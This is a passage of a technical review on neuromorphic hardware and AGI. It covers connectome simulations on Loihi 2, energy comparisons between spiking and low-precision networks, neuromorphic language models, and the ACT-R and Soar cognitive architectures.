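The third reply is that researchers have to discover the right algorithm, and that hardware affects where they look.

 

Jason Eshraghian, an engineer who also contributed to the workshop report, calls this the hardware lottery, in which promising ideas from neuroscience get lost because they run poorly on GPUs. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of unusual materials for neural computing, similarly observes that a device's physics determines which operations it can perform efficiently. For example, a learning rule that adjusts each synapse using only its own recent spikes is easier to implement on Loihi 2 than on a GPU, so researchers who rely on GPUs may never test it properly.

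This reply concerns what researchers will discover, so universality, which concerns what a machine can run, does not answer it. But the reply supports the capability claim only if brain-like hardware leads researchers to a general ability they could not feasibly have found otherwise. There is little sign of that yet. Cornelia Fermüller, a computer vision researcher at the same workshop, says that neuromorphic engineering has so far been limited to relatively low-level tasks. And once someone had found an algorithm for such an ability, a conventional computer could simulate it, though perhaps inefficiently.

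### What copied wiring has delivered

The fruit fly provides the best available test of copying a brain before understanding it. Neuroscientists have mapped its connectome, the full set of neurons and the synapses between them. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) fitted the brain of an adult fly, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, onto 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. They first merged the synapses that join the same two neurons, which left about 15 million connections. Some neurons still had more than 10,000 inputs, too many for a core's small memory. Many of those inputs had identical weights, so the team let them share memory entries, which cut the most entries needed for any neuron to 165.

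They then stimulated about 20 neurons that detect sugar and watched the activity spread to a few hundred others. Over ten runs, the average firing rates largely matched those from Brian 2, a standard program for simulating spiking networks on conventional computers. The team traced the remaining differences to simplifications made to suit the chip, such as a cap on the largest weights. Brian 2 took about 4.4 seconds to simulate one second of the fly's brain activity. The Loihi 2 chips took 54 milliseconds, or 12 milliseconds with coarser time steps. In a separate test with every neuron firing 40 times a second, the chips were only about three times faster. The comparison did not include a GPU.

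This is a real achievement for neuromorphic engineering, but the chips reproduced only the spread of activity through a wiring diagram. The simulated fly had no body. Its weights were fixed, which the memory-sharing method required, so it could not learn. All the neurons followed the same simple equation with the same time constants. Most importantly, the team judged the chips by how well they matched a conventional simulation, so the experiment could show that the chips were faster but not that they could do anything conventional hardware cannot.

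*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer et al., 2026) tested whether a fly's wiring could produce behaviour without training. The researchers built a spiking network of 172,433 neurons from the brain and nerve cord of one fly and put it in a simulated body. Smells and approaching objects set the firing of its sensory neurons, and a fixed rule turned the firing of its leg motor neurons into steps. The simulated fly reached 95 percent of 32 odour sources placed behind walls. When the researchers shuffled the connections but kept the number and type of connections each neuron had, it reached 18 percent. When they replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off, it reached 2 percent.

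That is good evidence that copied structure can produce useful behaviour that nobody programmed or trained. But of 15 pathways that biologists already understood, only seven passed outright. The neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump failed to drive the jump's motor neuron because the map leaves out electrical synapses, which help to carry the signal in a living fly. The researchers had to add that connection by hand. A smell activated 68 percent of the cells in which the fly forms odour memories, compared with 5 to 10 percent in a living fly, until the researchers cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15 percent of its original value. One pair of neurons excited cells that it should have inhibited.

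Minnick and colleagues could recognise these errors because they knew how a real fly behaves and what its neurons do. Anyone copying a human brain would know much less about it. Even for the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons and a long-established wiring diagram, the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) lists missing measurements of how quickly neurons respond and how strongly synapses act. Fellous and colleagues estimate that a neuromorphic copy of a fully mapped human brain is more than 20 years away.

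Imitationalists could answer that a neurocomputer needs only the general structure of a brain, because training would supply the rest. But success would then depend on the builders understanding learning rules well enough to choose the right one. As the results on Darwin3 showed, rules based on spike timing do not yet match conventional training.

### Birds, aeroplanes and spikes

Physics World's *Are neuromorphic systems the future of high-performance computing?* reports on a March 2022 debate of that question between four experts. Kwabena Boahen, who led the Neurogrid project, thought success would depend on packing in components at an exponential rate, as the chip industry had done, probably by building in three dimensions. Ralph Etienne-Cummings of Johns Hopkins University, who was on the same side, emphasised that the brain carries information in the intervals between spikes, and looked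 forward to better prosthetics.

Bill Dally, chief scientist at the chip company NVIDIA, replied that spikes are an inefficient way to represent numbers. For example, the converted neuron in the previous section needed 37 spikes to represent 0.37, while seven binary digits can distinguish all the whole numbers from 0 to 100. (A timing code would need far fewer spikes.) Dally thought neuromorphic systems would be useful for simulating biology. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, doubted that engineers could build large analogue networks with current technology, but thought neuromorphic chips could accelerate specific jobs, for instance in augmented-reality glasses. The share of the audience who agreed that neuromorphic systems were the future of high-performance computing rose from 46 percent to 56 percent, but the vote was not about AGI.

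The two sides disagreed less about applications than the vote suggests. Before the debate, Indiveri told Physics World that neuromorphic systems were best suited to processing sensor data quickly on very little power, as in a wristband that monitors a patient. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) likewise describes today's large neuromorphic machines as specialised accelerators rather than general replacements for GPUs.

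Dally also compared the problem to birds and aeroplanes. Aeroplanes have wings but do not flap them, so sceptics conclude that engineers should borrow selectively. Imitationalists count the first aeroplane as a success for imitation. The history partly supports both sides. The Wright brothers twisted their aeroplane's wings to steer, an idea they took from birds, and they flew before anyone had a complete theory of lift. But they also used propellers and tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Their example supports building before the theory is complete, but not copying a structure without knowing which features matter. The comparison also does not show whether intelligence needs spikes.

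One can expect brain-inspired AGI and still see no need for spikes. On this view, engineers should copy the brain's algorithms, because what a useful circuit does is usually much simpler than how it does it. For example, a small cluster of neurons in a crab produces the rhythm that works its stomach. The mechanism is very complicated, but a programmer can write a rhythm in one line of code. Cochlear implants likewise restore useful hearing without reproducing the tissue of the ear. Spikes might even be a handicap that evolution had to work around, since biology never had the option of a fast processor that does one step at a time.

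The argument is weakest where it moves from crabs to people. A rhythm is easy to define, but nobody can yet say nearly so precisely what the human cortex does. A more common reply gives up the claim about capability and defends the one about cost instead. On this view, the first AGI will probably run as software on ordinary chips, and event-driven hardware will become necessary later to make it affordable and small enough for a robot.

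### General systems on GPUs

Large networks on conventional hardware now do much of what people once thought only human brains could do. Under a lenient definition of AGI, such as Forrester's, these networks already qualify, so the capability claim is false and the brain is no longer the only proven general intelligence. The claim survives under a stricter definition, but its defenders have to name an ability that these systems still lack and show that conventional hardware is the reason.

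Continual learning is the obvious candidate for an ability that might need brain-like hardware. Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist whose statement appears in the workshop report, predicts that language models will never become humanlike AGI, partly because they cannot keep learning from experience and have no grounding in the world. Kanan wants systems that learn continually, simulate outcomes internally and have some form of body. None of these requirements is specific to one kind of chip. GPUs already change a network's weights constantly during training. The difficulty, Fellous and colleagues report, is that further learning tends to damage what a language model learned before. Language models and networks of spiking neurons would both need a way to add new knowledge while protecting the old.

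## Whether brain-like hardware would make general intelligence cheaper

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a dim light bulb. That figure is the main reason people are drawn to the idea that brain-like hardware would make general intelligence cheaper. Researchers can already test parts of this idea by running the same task on a brain-like chip and a conventional one and measuring the energy each uses.

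### Cheaper than what

The efficiency gain from neuromorphic hardware depends heavily on the task. *Modern Neuromorphic AI* (Simeone, 2026) collects comparisons between Intel's first Loihi chip and GPUs at roughly equal accuracy. Loihi was 109 times more efficient at recognising spoken keywords and 100 times more efficient at classifying small images, but only twice as efficient at marking out the objects in an image.

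The comparison also depends on how the GPU is used. A GPU serving one user has to fetch all the network's weights for that user alone, while one serving a hundred users can share each fetch among them. A neuromorphic chip will also compare better against a GPU using 16-bit numbers than against the same GPU using 4-bit ones. And since a less accurate network usually costs less to run, the comparison means little unless both networks are about equally accurate.

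Some tests count only part of the energy that neuromorphic hardware uses. *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) compares a single SpiNNaker2 chip with a consumer CPU and GPU. SpiNNaker2 was faster and used less energy while the network was running, but it needed 10 to 100 times more energy than the other two for interfacing with the hardware.

Nearly all the measurements are of running trained networks. Developers still train large spiking networks on GPUs, so there is little evidence on whether brain-like hardware would make training cheaper. Training could certainly be more efficient. Patel and Singh cite an estimate that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took 1,287 megawatt-hours. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years, roughly 1/370 as much. But much of that gap could come from how the brain learns rather than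 what it is made of.

A claim worth testing is therefore that a complete neuromorphic machine needs many times less energy or money than the best conventional machine of the same general ability. Nobody has tested this, and the existing evidence comes from small networks and calculations.

### Where the saving comes from and when it disappears

Spiking chips should save energy by replacing multiplications with additions and by moving less data, but replacing multiplications can require moving more data. *STEP* (2025), a test platform for spiking transformers, assumes 4.6 picojoules for a multiplication plus an addition, 0.9 for an addition alone, and 3.12 for each bit fetched from a 16-megabyte on-chip memory. Avoiding a multiplication saves 3.7 picojoules, while fetching an 8-bit weight uses 25. If a neuron spikes twice and the chip has to fetch the weight again, the extra fetch uses nearly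 seven times the energy saved by avoiding one multiplication. By these estimates, a spiking transformer used slightly less energy for arithmetic than a low-precision ordinary one, but more overall.

Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, worked out when spikes are worth having. They paired each spiking network with an ordinary "twin" that can represent the same values. A neuron that runs for five time steps can send between zero and five spikes, which makes six possible values, so its twin needs three bits. Leaving out some small terms, the energy per neuron is roughly:

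Spiking: N × T × s × (A + W + M)

Ordinary: N × d × (B + W + bM)

N is the number of inputs, T the number of time steps, s the fraction of inputs that spike in each step, and d the fraction of the twin's inputs that are not zero. A is the energy of an addition, B of a multiplication and addition, W of fetching a weight, and M of sending one bit as a separate message. The twin's values have b bits each. (The twin can also send all its values in a steady stream, zeros included, when that is cheaper.)

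The spiking network's energy use grows in proportion to T × s, while b grows only with the logarithm of T, so spikes have to become rarer as the number of time steps rises. With energy use typical of neuromorphic chips, 8-bit weights and a twin whose inputs were 80 percent zeros, the spiking network used as much energy as its twin at a spike rate of 29.7 percent for one time step and 8.2 percent for three. With 4-bit weights and five steps, the spike rate had to be below 5.7 percent.

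Yan and colleagues then measured the activity of real networks and put it into their energy model. These are their results for VGG16, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories:

| Time steps | Accuracy of spiking network | Spike rate | Energy relative to twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.1% | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| 5 | 91.8% | 7.1% | 1.41 |
| 7 | 93.1% | 8.2% | 2.24 |

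The two networks were about equally accurate. The spiking network used less energy only at the setting where both were mediocre, and it saved only about 1 percent there, even though the calculation assumed that the spiking chip could reuse each weight across time steps without fetching it again.

Simeone describes a similar pattern, in which a neuromorphic system uses more energy with each time step until its consumption approaches that of a conventional network. Simeone sees the benefit as flexibility, because a user can stop early and accept a slightly less accurate answer for much less energy. Yan and colleagues' networks went well past the break-even point, probably because they were compared with a low-precision network rather than a standard one.

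### Better conventional rivals

Low-precision arithmetic has changed the comparison considerably. Ordinary networks can work with much coarser numbers than the 16-bit ones they commonly use. Patel and Singh describe a method that compresses a language model's weights to three or four bits with minimal loss of accuracy. Going from 16 bits to four cuts the weight data a chip must fetch by three-quarters, without brain-like hardware.

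Lower numerical precision can save a lot of energy in spiking networks as well as non-spiking ones. *SpikeQ* (2026) calculates that memory took 78.6 percent of the energy used by one spiking image classifier. Reducing the classifier's weights to four bits cut its total energy use by a factor of 6.75, while its neurons fired almost exactly as often as before.

*BiSpikCLM* (2026), which presents a spiking language model, argues that low-precision networks still depend on dense multiplication, whereas spiking networks can skip computation for neurons that aren't firing. This is a good argument against GPUs, because their threads work in lockstep and skipping irregularly scattered zeros mostly leaves parts of the chip idle. But ordinary networks contain zeros too, and a chip can skip them efficiently without using spikes.

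Conventional processors can also get better at running spiking networks. *SpikeStream* (2025) ran a spiking image classifier on a cluster of general-purpose cores based on RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. The engineers added a small extension that streams in the weights each spike needs, so the cores spend less time working out where each weight is. This raised the cluster's utilisation from 9 percent to 52 percent and made it 4.39 times faster. It was then 2.38 times faster than Loihi and 3.46 times more energy-efficient than LSMCore, both neuromorphic chips designed to run spiking networks. Loihi is an old chip, so the result is weaker evidence about Loihi 2.

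In *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions*, Scheffler (2026) uses extensions of this kind for physical simulation and sparse algebra as well as spiking networks. A chip with several uses has a larger market, which should help lower its price.

### Language models on Loihi 2

*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant measurement for AGI, from a language model with 370 million parameters running on 24 Loihi 2 chips. The model's main weights are all −1, 0 or +1 (times a scaling factor), so the chip can add, subtract or skip instead of multiplying. The model also replaces attention, the transformer mechanism that looks back over all the earlier text, with a running memory of fixed size. The energy per token (a word or part of a word) therefore stays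 the same however long the text gets.

Abreu and colleagues compared this system with two transformers on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU module for devices such as robots, and with the same 370-million-parameter model on an H100, a data-centre GPU. Each machine handled one text at a time. The table gives millijoules per token, with each system's best result for writing:

| System | Writing | Reading 500 tokens | Reading 16,000 tokens |
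|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, 370 million parameters | 405 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Jetson, Llama-style, 400 million | 719 | 11.7 | 11.5 |
| Jetson, Qwen, 500 million | 785 | 17.9 | 5.3 |
| H100, same model as Loihi 2 | 9,800 | 6.1 | 0.9 |

When generating text, Loihi 2 used a little over half as much energy as the Jetson and a twenty-fourth as much as the H100, and it was almost three times faster than the Jetson. But when reading a long text, the H100 used only a quarter of Loihi 2's energy, because it could process many tokens in parallel and use each fetched weight for all of them. A data centre gets a similar benefit by combining requests from many users. Abreu and colleagues did not test this, so their result is more relevant to a robot or a phone than to a data centre.

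Even the comparison with the Jetson reflects differences other than the chip. The transformers used 16-bit numbers, so part of Loihi 2's advantage may come from its model's coarser weights. The models also differ in ability. Qwen averaged 51.1 percent on six multiple-choice tests, compared with 39.6 percent for the original version of the Loihi model and about 33 percent for guessing. Abreu and colleagues also left out the layers that convert words to numbers and back, and in preliminary work the output layer alone took seven more chips.

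Abreu and colleagues had estimated from single-chip data that writing would take 59 millijoules per token. In the experiment, the full 24-chip system used 405 millijoules, nearly seven times as much. They expect further optimisation to bring the system's energy use closer to the estimate.

Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, trained the same model to produce more zeros. Before each layer, a learned threshold turns small values into zero, which eliminated 80 percent of the multiplications and additions that would run on Loihi 2. They estimated the new model's energy use from the earlier measurements, without running it on the chip. They assumed that computing time falls in proportion to the remaining operations, a fivefold reduction, and that less traffic between chips gives another 7 percent. On these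 assumptions, the model would use 5.4 times less energy, or 75 millijoules per token. Its average score on reasoning tests fell from 41.9 to 39.7 percent.

Their headline projection is 37 times the speed of a transformer on the Jetson, with one-sixteenth of the energy. Both figures are for reading a 500-token prompt, where the Jetson does worst. For generating text, the projected energy advantage is about tenfold, which would still be impressive if a chip achieved it.

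### Spiking language models

The language model on Loihi 2 sends whole numbers between neurons rather than all-or-nothing spikes. Language models that do use spikes tend to run badly on ordinary chips. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) roughly estimates that its spiking model, with 194 million parameters, used 2,848 millijoules per token on a GPU, compared with 905 for a conventional model of similar size. The spiking model drew less power but took four times as long.

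Its successor, *SymbolicLight V2* (2026), ran on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. Fetching only the data that active parts of the network needed cut the estimated energy for writing by 27.6 percent. The comparison is useful because the weights and the chip stayed the same. Only part of the model is spiking, so a purely spiking model might save more.

The April 2026 *Spike-driven Large Language Model* makes a much bolder claim, reporting energy use seven times lower than that of earlier spiking language models and up to 13 times lower than that of an ordinary 4-bit model. Its method converts existing transformers with 7 to 14 billion parameters by rounding each value to a whole number of spikes and then spreading those spikes over time. Allowing negative spikes halves the number of time steps, and clipping small values to zero cuts the firing rate from about 50 percent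 to 20 or even 10 percent.

That second figure is hard to reconcile with the results from *STEP* and from Yan and colleagues, who also compared spiking networks with low-precision ones. If fetching weights takes most of the energy, a 13-fold saving requires the spikes to avoid more than nine-tenths of those fetches. This is difficult when a tenth of the neurons fire at each of several steps. The paper offers its model as inspiration for the next generation of neuromorphic chips, and measuring the model's energy use on one of those chips would show whether the saving is real.

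SpikingBrain, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is the best-known attempt to build large models along these lines. *SpikingBrain* (2025) describes models with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters, which the team trained on GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. The team later cited a theoretical energy saving of more than 40-fold for the smaller model, but the comparison was with 16-bit arithmetic.

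In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) converted a Qwen transformer into a 5-billion-parameter model that kept most of its ability. On GPUs, the new model began answering a four-million-token prompt in a tenth of the time the original took. The speedup comes from replacing most of the attention mechanism, not from spikes. The replacements need less computation because they keep a compressed summary of the text or process only parts of it.

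For the spiking part, Pan and colleagues designed a circuit that represents each 8-bit number as seven one-bit steps, about 36 percent of which contain a spike. In simulation, the circuit drew 317 milliwatts, compared with 593 for a conventional 8-bit design, and took up 71 percent less area. But it receives the seven steps one after another, so it may take longer. If it takes more than 1.9 times as long as the conventional design to do the same work, it uses more energy despite drawing less power. Pan and colleagues report power and area, but not energy per token.

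Spiking networks that run on neuromorphic chips are far smaller than any of these. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) list 13 examples in *Bridging Quantized Artificial Neural Networks and Neuromorphic Hardware*. The largest, their own network on the Darwin3 chip, has 12 million parameters and correctly classifies 53.6 percent of images on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories.

### A memristor chip

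Memristor grids might save more than digital spiking chips, because their weights never move. In July 2026, researchers at Peking University reported a memristor chip that ran one reconstruction task up to 478 times faster than an A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020.

A figure like this applies only to work that suits the grid. If such work takes up 90 percent of a larger system's running time and a memristor chip does it 478 times faster, the whole system becomes only 9.8 times faster, because the other 10 percent takes as long as before. General intelligence presumably involves many kinds of work, and nobody knows how much of it would suit memristors. Speed is also different from energy use, though the two often improve together.

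### What 20 watts is worth

Intel's Hala Point, with 1.15 billion neurons and a maximum of 2,600 watts, gives a rough idea of how far present neuromorphic hardware is from the brain's efficiency. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 75 times as many, so a machine with that many would draw about 190 kilowatts, nearly 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts.

The gap is wider when measured by synapses. Hala Point has 128 billion, and the brain has about 10^14, or 780 times as many. A machine with as many synapses as the brain would draw about 2 megawatts, 100,000 times as much as the brain, not counting the extra power needed to connect so many chips. But Intel says Hala Point can run 20 times faster than the brain. If the larger machine could do the same without drawing more power, it would use about 5,000 times the brain's energy for each second of brain activity.

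Despite these numbers, AGI could be affordable even if it were extremely inefficient, as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out. A machine 10,000 times less efficient than a brain would draw 200 kilowatts. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $20 an hour, which is less than many people earn. Byrnes's argument counters the claim that AGI will have to wait for brain-like efficiency, but it doesn't settle whether better hardware would be worth having.

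Energy efficiency would matter if people wanted a lot of these machines. A million of them would need 200 gigawatts. Patel and Singh cite an estimate that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. A tenfold improvement in efficiency would reduce the power needed for the million machines to 20 gigawatts. It would also make a big difference to a robot that has to carry its own battery.

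However, buying the hardware may cost more than powering it. If the 200-kilowatt machine consisted of 286 GPUs that each drew 700 watts and cost $30,000, buying them would cost about $196 an hour over five years of constant use, almost ten times as much as powering them. Neuromorphic chips would therefore have to be cheap to buy as well as to run, which is hard for those that store all their weights on the chip. For example, the small model that occupied 24 Loihi 2 chips would fit comfortably in the memory of one Jetson.

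### Hardware gains and algorithmic gains

Better algorithms also make AI cheaper. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a twofold gain like the one measured on Loihi 2 equals less than five months of algorithmic progress, and a hundredfold gain equals about two and a half years.

The comparison is loose because Ho and colleagues' estimate is of the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability, not the energy needed to run it. The two are related, since a better training method can produce a smaller model that is just as capable. But developers can also use the gain to build a model that reasons for longer and uses more energy per answer. Hardware and algorithmic gains multiply when the new algorithms run well on the new hardware. Richter and colleagues'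 projected 5.4-fold saving requires both retraining the network and a chip that can exploit the zeros.

Conventional hardware has been improving too, though more slowly. According to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the energy efficiency of computing has doubled about every 1.57 years. The article predicts that this trend will flatten as conventional circuits approach a minimum of around 100 femtojoules per operation, after which further progress will need new devices and materials. This may be the best long-term argument that brain-like hardware would make general intelligence cheaper. But it supports memristors and other new devices more than digital chips such as Loihi 2 and Darwin3, which use conventional transistors and face the same limit.

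### Who is betting on it

Most spending on AI hardware goes to chips that are not neuromorphic. Patel and Singh report that GPUs account for about 80 percent of revenue from AI chips, and that the five largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on data centres in 2025. They judge neuromorphic computing promising but not ready for the largest models, and for the near term they prefer processing in memory, which puts arithmetic circuits in or next to ordinary memory chips. This shares the brain's advantage of keeping computation close to memory, but does not use spikes.

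Publicly funded researchers are more willing to pursue the full approach. The Chinese Academy of Sciences continues to develop SpikingBrain and spike-driven language models, and the European Research Council supports Simeone's work on neuromorphic AI. Among the big chip companies, Intel has made the clearest commitment, though a cautious one. On Lip-Bu Tan's schedule as of November 2026, Intel's new architecture would be ready between 2036 and 2041, and it may not be neuromorphic.

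## How cognitive models work

Cognitive models run well on ordinary computers, and researchers judge them by how closely they match people. A pocket calculator adds 47 and 38 correctly, but it is a poor model of a child doing the same sum. The child sometimes forgets to carry the 1 and answers 75, takes longer over sums that involve carrying, and gets faster with practice. A psychologically grounded model has to reproduce these errors, reaction times and improvements as well as the right answers.

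This extra evidence matters because different mental processes can give the same right answers. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that can tell two such processes apart, the two-step task. A player chooses one of two rockets. Each rocket usually flies to its own planet, but 30 percent of the time it flies to the other rocket's planet. On arrival, the player chooses one of two aliens, who may or may not have treasure. Suppose rocket A unexpectedly flies to B's planet and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats whatever was rewarded (model-free learning) will choose A again, while one who thinks about where the rockets usually go (model-based learning) will switch to B. Human players show a mixture of the two.

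No model can match a person in every respect. Da Pelo and colleagues repeat an old joke that the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one. A theory has to leave most things out, and cognitive modellers disagree about what to keep.

### ACT-R

ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought – Rational) is a cognitive architecture that the psychologist John Anderson and others developed at Carnegie Mellon University. *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood* (Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the one psychologists use most, with about 1,000 publications. To model a particular task, a researcher must add the knowledge that the task requires. The architecture then determines how long each step takes and where mistakes are likely.

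ACT-R has separate modules for seeing, moving, keeping track of the current goal and remembering facts, among other things. Each module communicates with the rest of the system through a buffer that holds one small bundle of information, called a chunk, such as "3 + 4 = 7". Skills take the form of if-then production rules, such as "if the goal is to add two numbers, then retrieve their sum from memory". When the "if" part of a rule matches the contents of the buffers, the rule can fire, which takes 50 milliseconds by default. Only one rule can fire at a time, and memory can deliver only one chunk at a time.

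How quickly memory delivers a chunk depends on the chunk's activation, B:

B = ln(Σ tᵢ^−d)

T = F e^−B

Here tᵢ is the number of seconds since the i-th time the model used the chunk, d is the rate of decay, and Σ means adding up the terms for all past uses. T is the retrieval time, and F is a constant that converts activation into seconds.

Suppose d is 0.5, F is 1 second, and the model used a fact 1, 10 and 100 seconds ago. The three terms are 1, 0.316 and 0.1, which add up to 1.416. The activation is ln(1.416), or about 0.35, and recall takes about 0.7 seconds. Without the most recent use, the sum is only 0.416, the activation is −0.88 and recall takes about 2.4 seconds. Forgetting is fast at first and then slows down. A single use loses 68 percent of its strength between 1 and 10 seconds, then takes another 90 seconds to lose 68 percent of what remains.

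In *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), John Laird, who helped create the rival architecture Soar, describes a chunk's activation as representing how likely the chunk is to be useful in future. ACT-R adds random noise to activation, so the model sometimes retrieves the wrong fact. The model may never retrieve a chunk with very low activation.

Context matters too. The full equation, as *Hybrid Personalization Using Declarative and Procedural Memory Modules of the Cognitive Architecture* (2025) sets it out, is:

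A = B + Σ Wⱼ Sⱼ

The total activation A replaces B in the equation for retrieval time. Each cue j in the current situation adds activation according to how much attention it gets (Wⱼ) and how strongly it is linked to the fact (Sⱼ). In the usual version, Sⱼ is a constant minus the logarithm of the number of facts that share the cue, so a cue shared by many facts adds less activation to each.

This explains the fan effect, a well-known finding about memory. People who have memorised sentences such as "A hippie is in the park" are slower to recognise them if they have also learned that the hippie is in other places. Suppose the cues "hippie" and "park" each have a weight of 0.5. If the hippie appears in three sentences rather than one, each sentence's activation falls by 0.5 × ln 3, or about 0.55. Retrieval then takes 1.7 times as long, so a recall that took 0.7 seconds would take 1.2 seconds.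 *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues, 2026) reports that ACT-R's timing on this task closely follows human data.

ACT-R also learns which rules to use. Each rule has a utility, U, which changes after a reward:

U_new = U_old + α(R − U_old)

R is the reward minus the time since the rule fired, and α is the learning rate. For example, if a rule with a utility of 5 fires 2 seconds before a reward of 10, R is 8. With a learning rate of 0.2, the utility rises to 5.6. When several rules match, the one with the highest utility is usually chosen, though noise also affects the choice.

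Practice also produces new rules. Suppose one rule starts a memory search for the sum of 3 and 4, the search takes 0.7 seconds, and another rule starts typing the answer, for a total of 0.8 seconds. ACT-R can combine the two rules into one that goes straight from "3 + 4" to typing 7, which takes 0.05 seconds. The new rule starts with a low utility and gains a little each time the model recreates it, so it replaces the old method gradually. Psychologists see this kind of gradual speed-up when people practise a skill.

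A good fit between ACT-R and human data can be weak evidence for a model, because the architecture has dozens of adjustable parameters. Modellers have also tended to use lenient measures of fit. Stocco and colleagues looked at 15 ACT-R journal articles from the previous two years and found that none used likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to what people did. Correlation is a common alternative, but a model's reaction times can correlate perfectly with people's while being twice as long.

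### Soar

ACT-R's designers mainly want to explain human behaviour, while Soar's mainly want to build capable AI agents. Soar dates from the early 1980s and has controlled robots and computer game characters. Its basic unit of thought is the operator, which can be a physical action, such as moving forward, or a mental one, such as adding two numbers.

Laird's *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) describes a decision cycle with five phases. Soar takes in new information from its senses and long-term memories. Rules firing in parallel then propose operators that suit the situation and compare them. A fixed procedure selects one operator. More rules carry it out, and any resulting commands go to the motor system and other modules. In ACT-R, a single rule contains both an action and the conditions for it. Soar spreads this knowledge over many rules, so an agent can have rules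 for performing an action but none for evaluating it.

When an agent lacks the knowledge to continue, Soar reaches an impasse. The agent may have no operator to consider, several it cannot choose between, or one it has selected but cannot carry out. Soar then creates a substate, a separate workspace in which the agent can use all its usual abilities to solve the problem.

Suppose a robot in a corridor wants to get to the kitchen and has no rule for choosing between two doors. Soar treats this as an impasse and creates a substate, in which the robot imagines going through each door and finds that the left one leads to the kitchen. The robot records a preference for the left door, which ends the impasse, and Soar deletes the substate. If the robot hits a further impasse while it is planning, Soar creates another substate inside the first. Because Soar plans by resolving impasses in this way,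 it needs no special planning module.

Soar learns from impasses through chunking. A chunk in Soar is a learned rule, whereas in ACT-R it is a piece of information. Soar traces back through the reasoning in the substate to find which facts about the original situation the result depended on. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. In the example, the rule's conditions would include the corridor, the kitchen and the door, but not the robot's battery level, because the reasoning never used it. The rule would therefore also apply when the battery was low. The next time the robot faces this choice, the rule fires immediately, so there is no impasse.

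Chunking is useful for building agents but is a less accurate model of how people learn. A Soar agent can use a new rule after learning it once, while people usually need repetition. Laird reports that researchers who wanted to model human skill learning closely had to change Soar so that it used a rule only after learning it several times. Soar's working memory also has no size limit, which makes complex agents easier to build but makes Soar less likely to reproduce the mistakes people make when they have too much to keep in mind. The fan effect follows from the activation equation in ACT-R, but when Ganeriwala and colleagues modelled it in Soar, they simulated the delay by requiring extra decision cycles when several memories matched.

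ACT-R is worse than Soar at planning. Ganeriwala and colleagues gave both architectures a puzzle that requires measuring out 2 litres of water using a 3-litre jug and a 5-litre jug. Their Soar model used its memory of past events to avoid returning to earlier positions. They warn that the ACT-R model does not consider the long-term results of its moves, so it can get stuck in loops unless a modeller adds a way of planning.

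### The Common Model of Cognition

Despite these differences, ACT-R and Soar have converged on much the same overall design. In 2017 Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom published a summary of what these and similar architectures share. Researchers now call this shared design the Common Model of Cognition. It has five main parts: perception, working memory, procedural memory for skills, declarative memory for facts and experiences, and motor control. The other parts communicate mostly through working memory.

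The model works in cycles. In each cycle, procedural memory selects a single action based on the contents of working memory. That action changes working memory, which sets up the next cycle. In models of people, a cycle takes about 50 milliseconds, so a ten-second decision would involve about 200 cycles. The model has no extra modules for planning or language, so both have to come from long sequences of simple steps.

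Ganeriwala and colleagues report that Stocco and other researchers tested this design against brain scans. The researchers matched the model's parts to brain regions and used fMRI data from people doing a range of tasks to estimate how activity in each region influenced the others. The Common Model explained the data far better than several other possible layouts.

That supports the layout, but such a comparison can only find the best of the candidates researchers propose. Kriegeskorte and Douglas also note that these analyses mostly use the overall activity of each region and do not capture the information that regions exchange. The scans therefore give little evidence on whether the brain uses anything like production rules or whether memories follow the activation equation.

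### Bayesian models of concept learning

Bayesian models predict behaviour from the best answer to a problem, without modelling the thought processes involved. According to Kriegeskorte and Douglas, researchers first used them for basic perception and movement, and later for complex thinking, including how people understand the physical and social world.

Concept learning is a good example because people do it from remarkably little evidence. A child who has seen a few dogs can usually recognise another, although the examples are also consistent with "animal" or "brown thing". Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis h after seeing examples x:

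P(h | x) = P(x | h) P(h) / P(x)

P(h), the prior, is how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand. P(x | h), the likelihood, is how probable the examples would be if the hypothesis were true. P(x) is the same for every hypothesis and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

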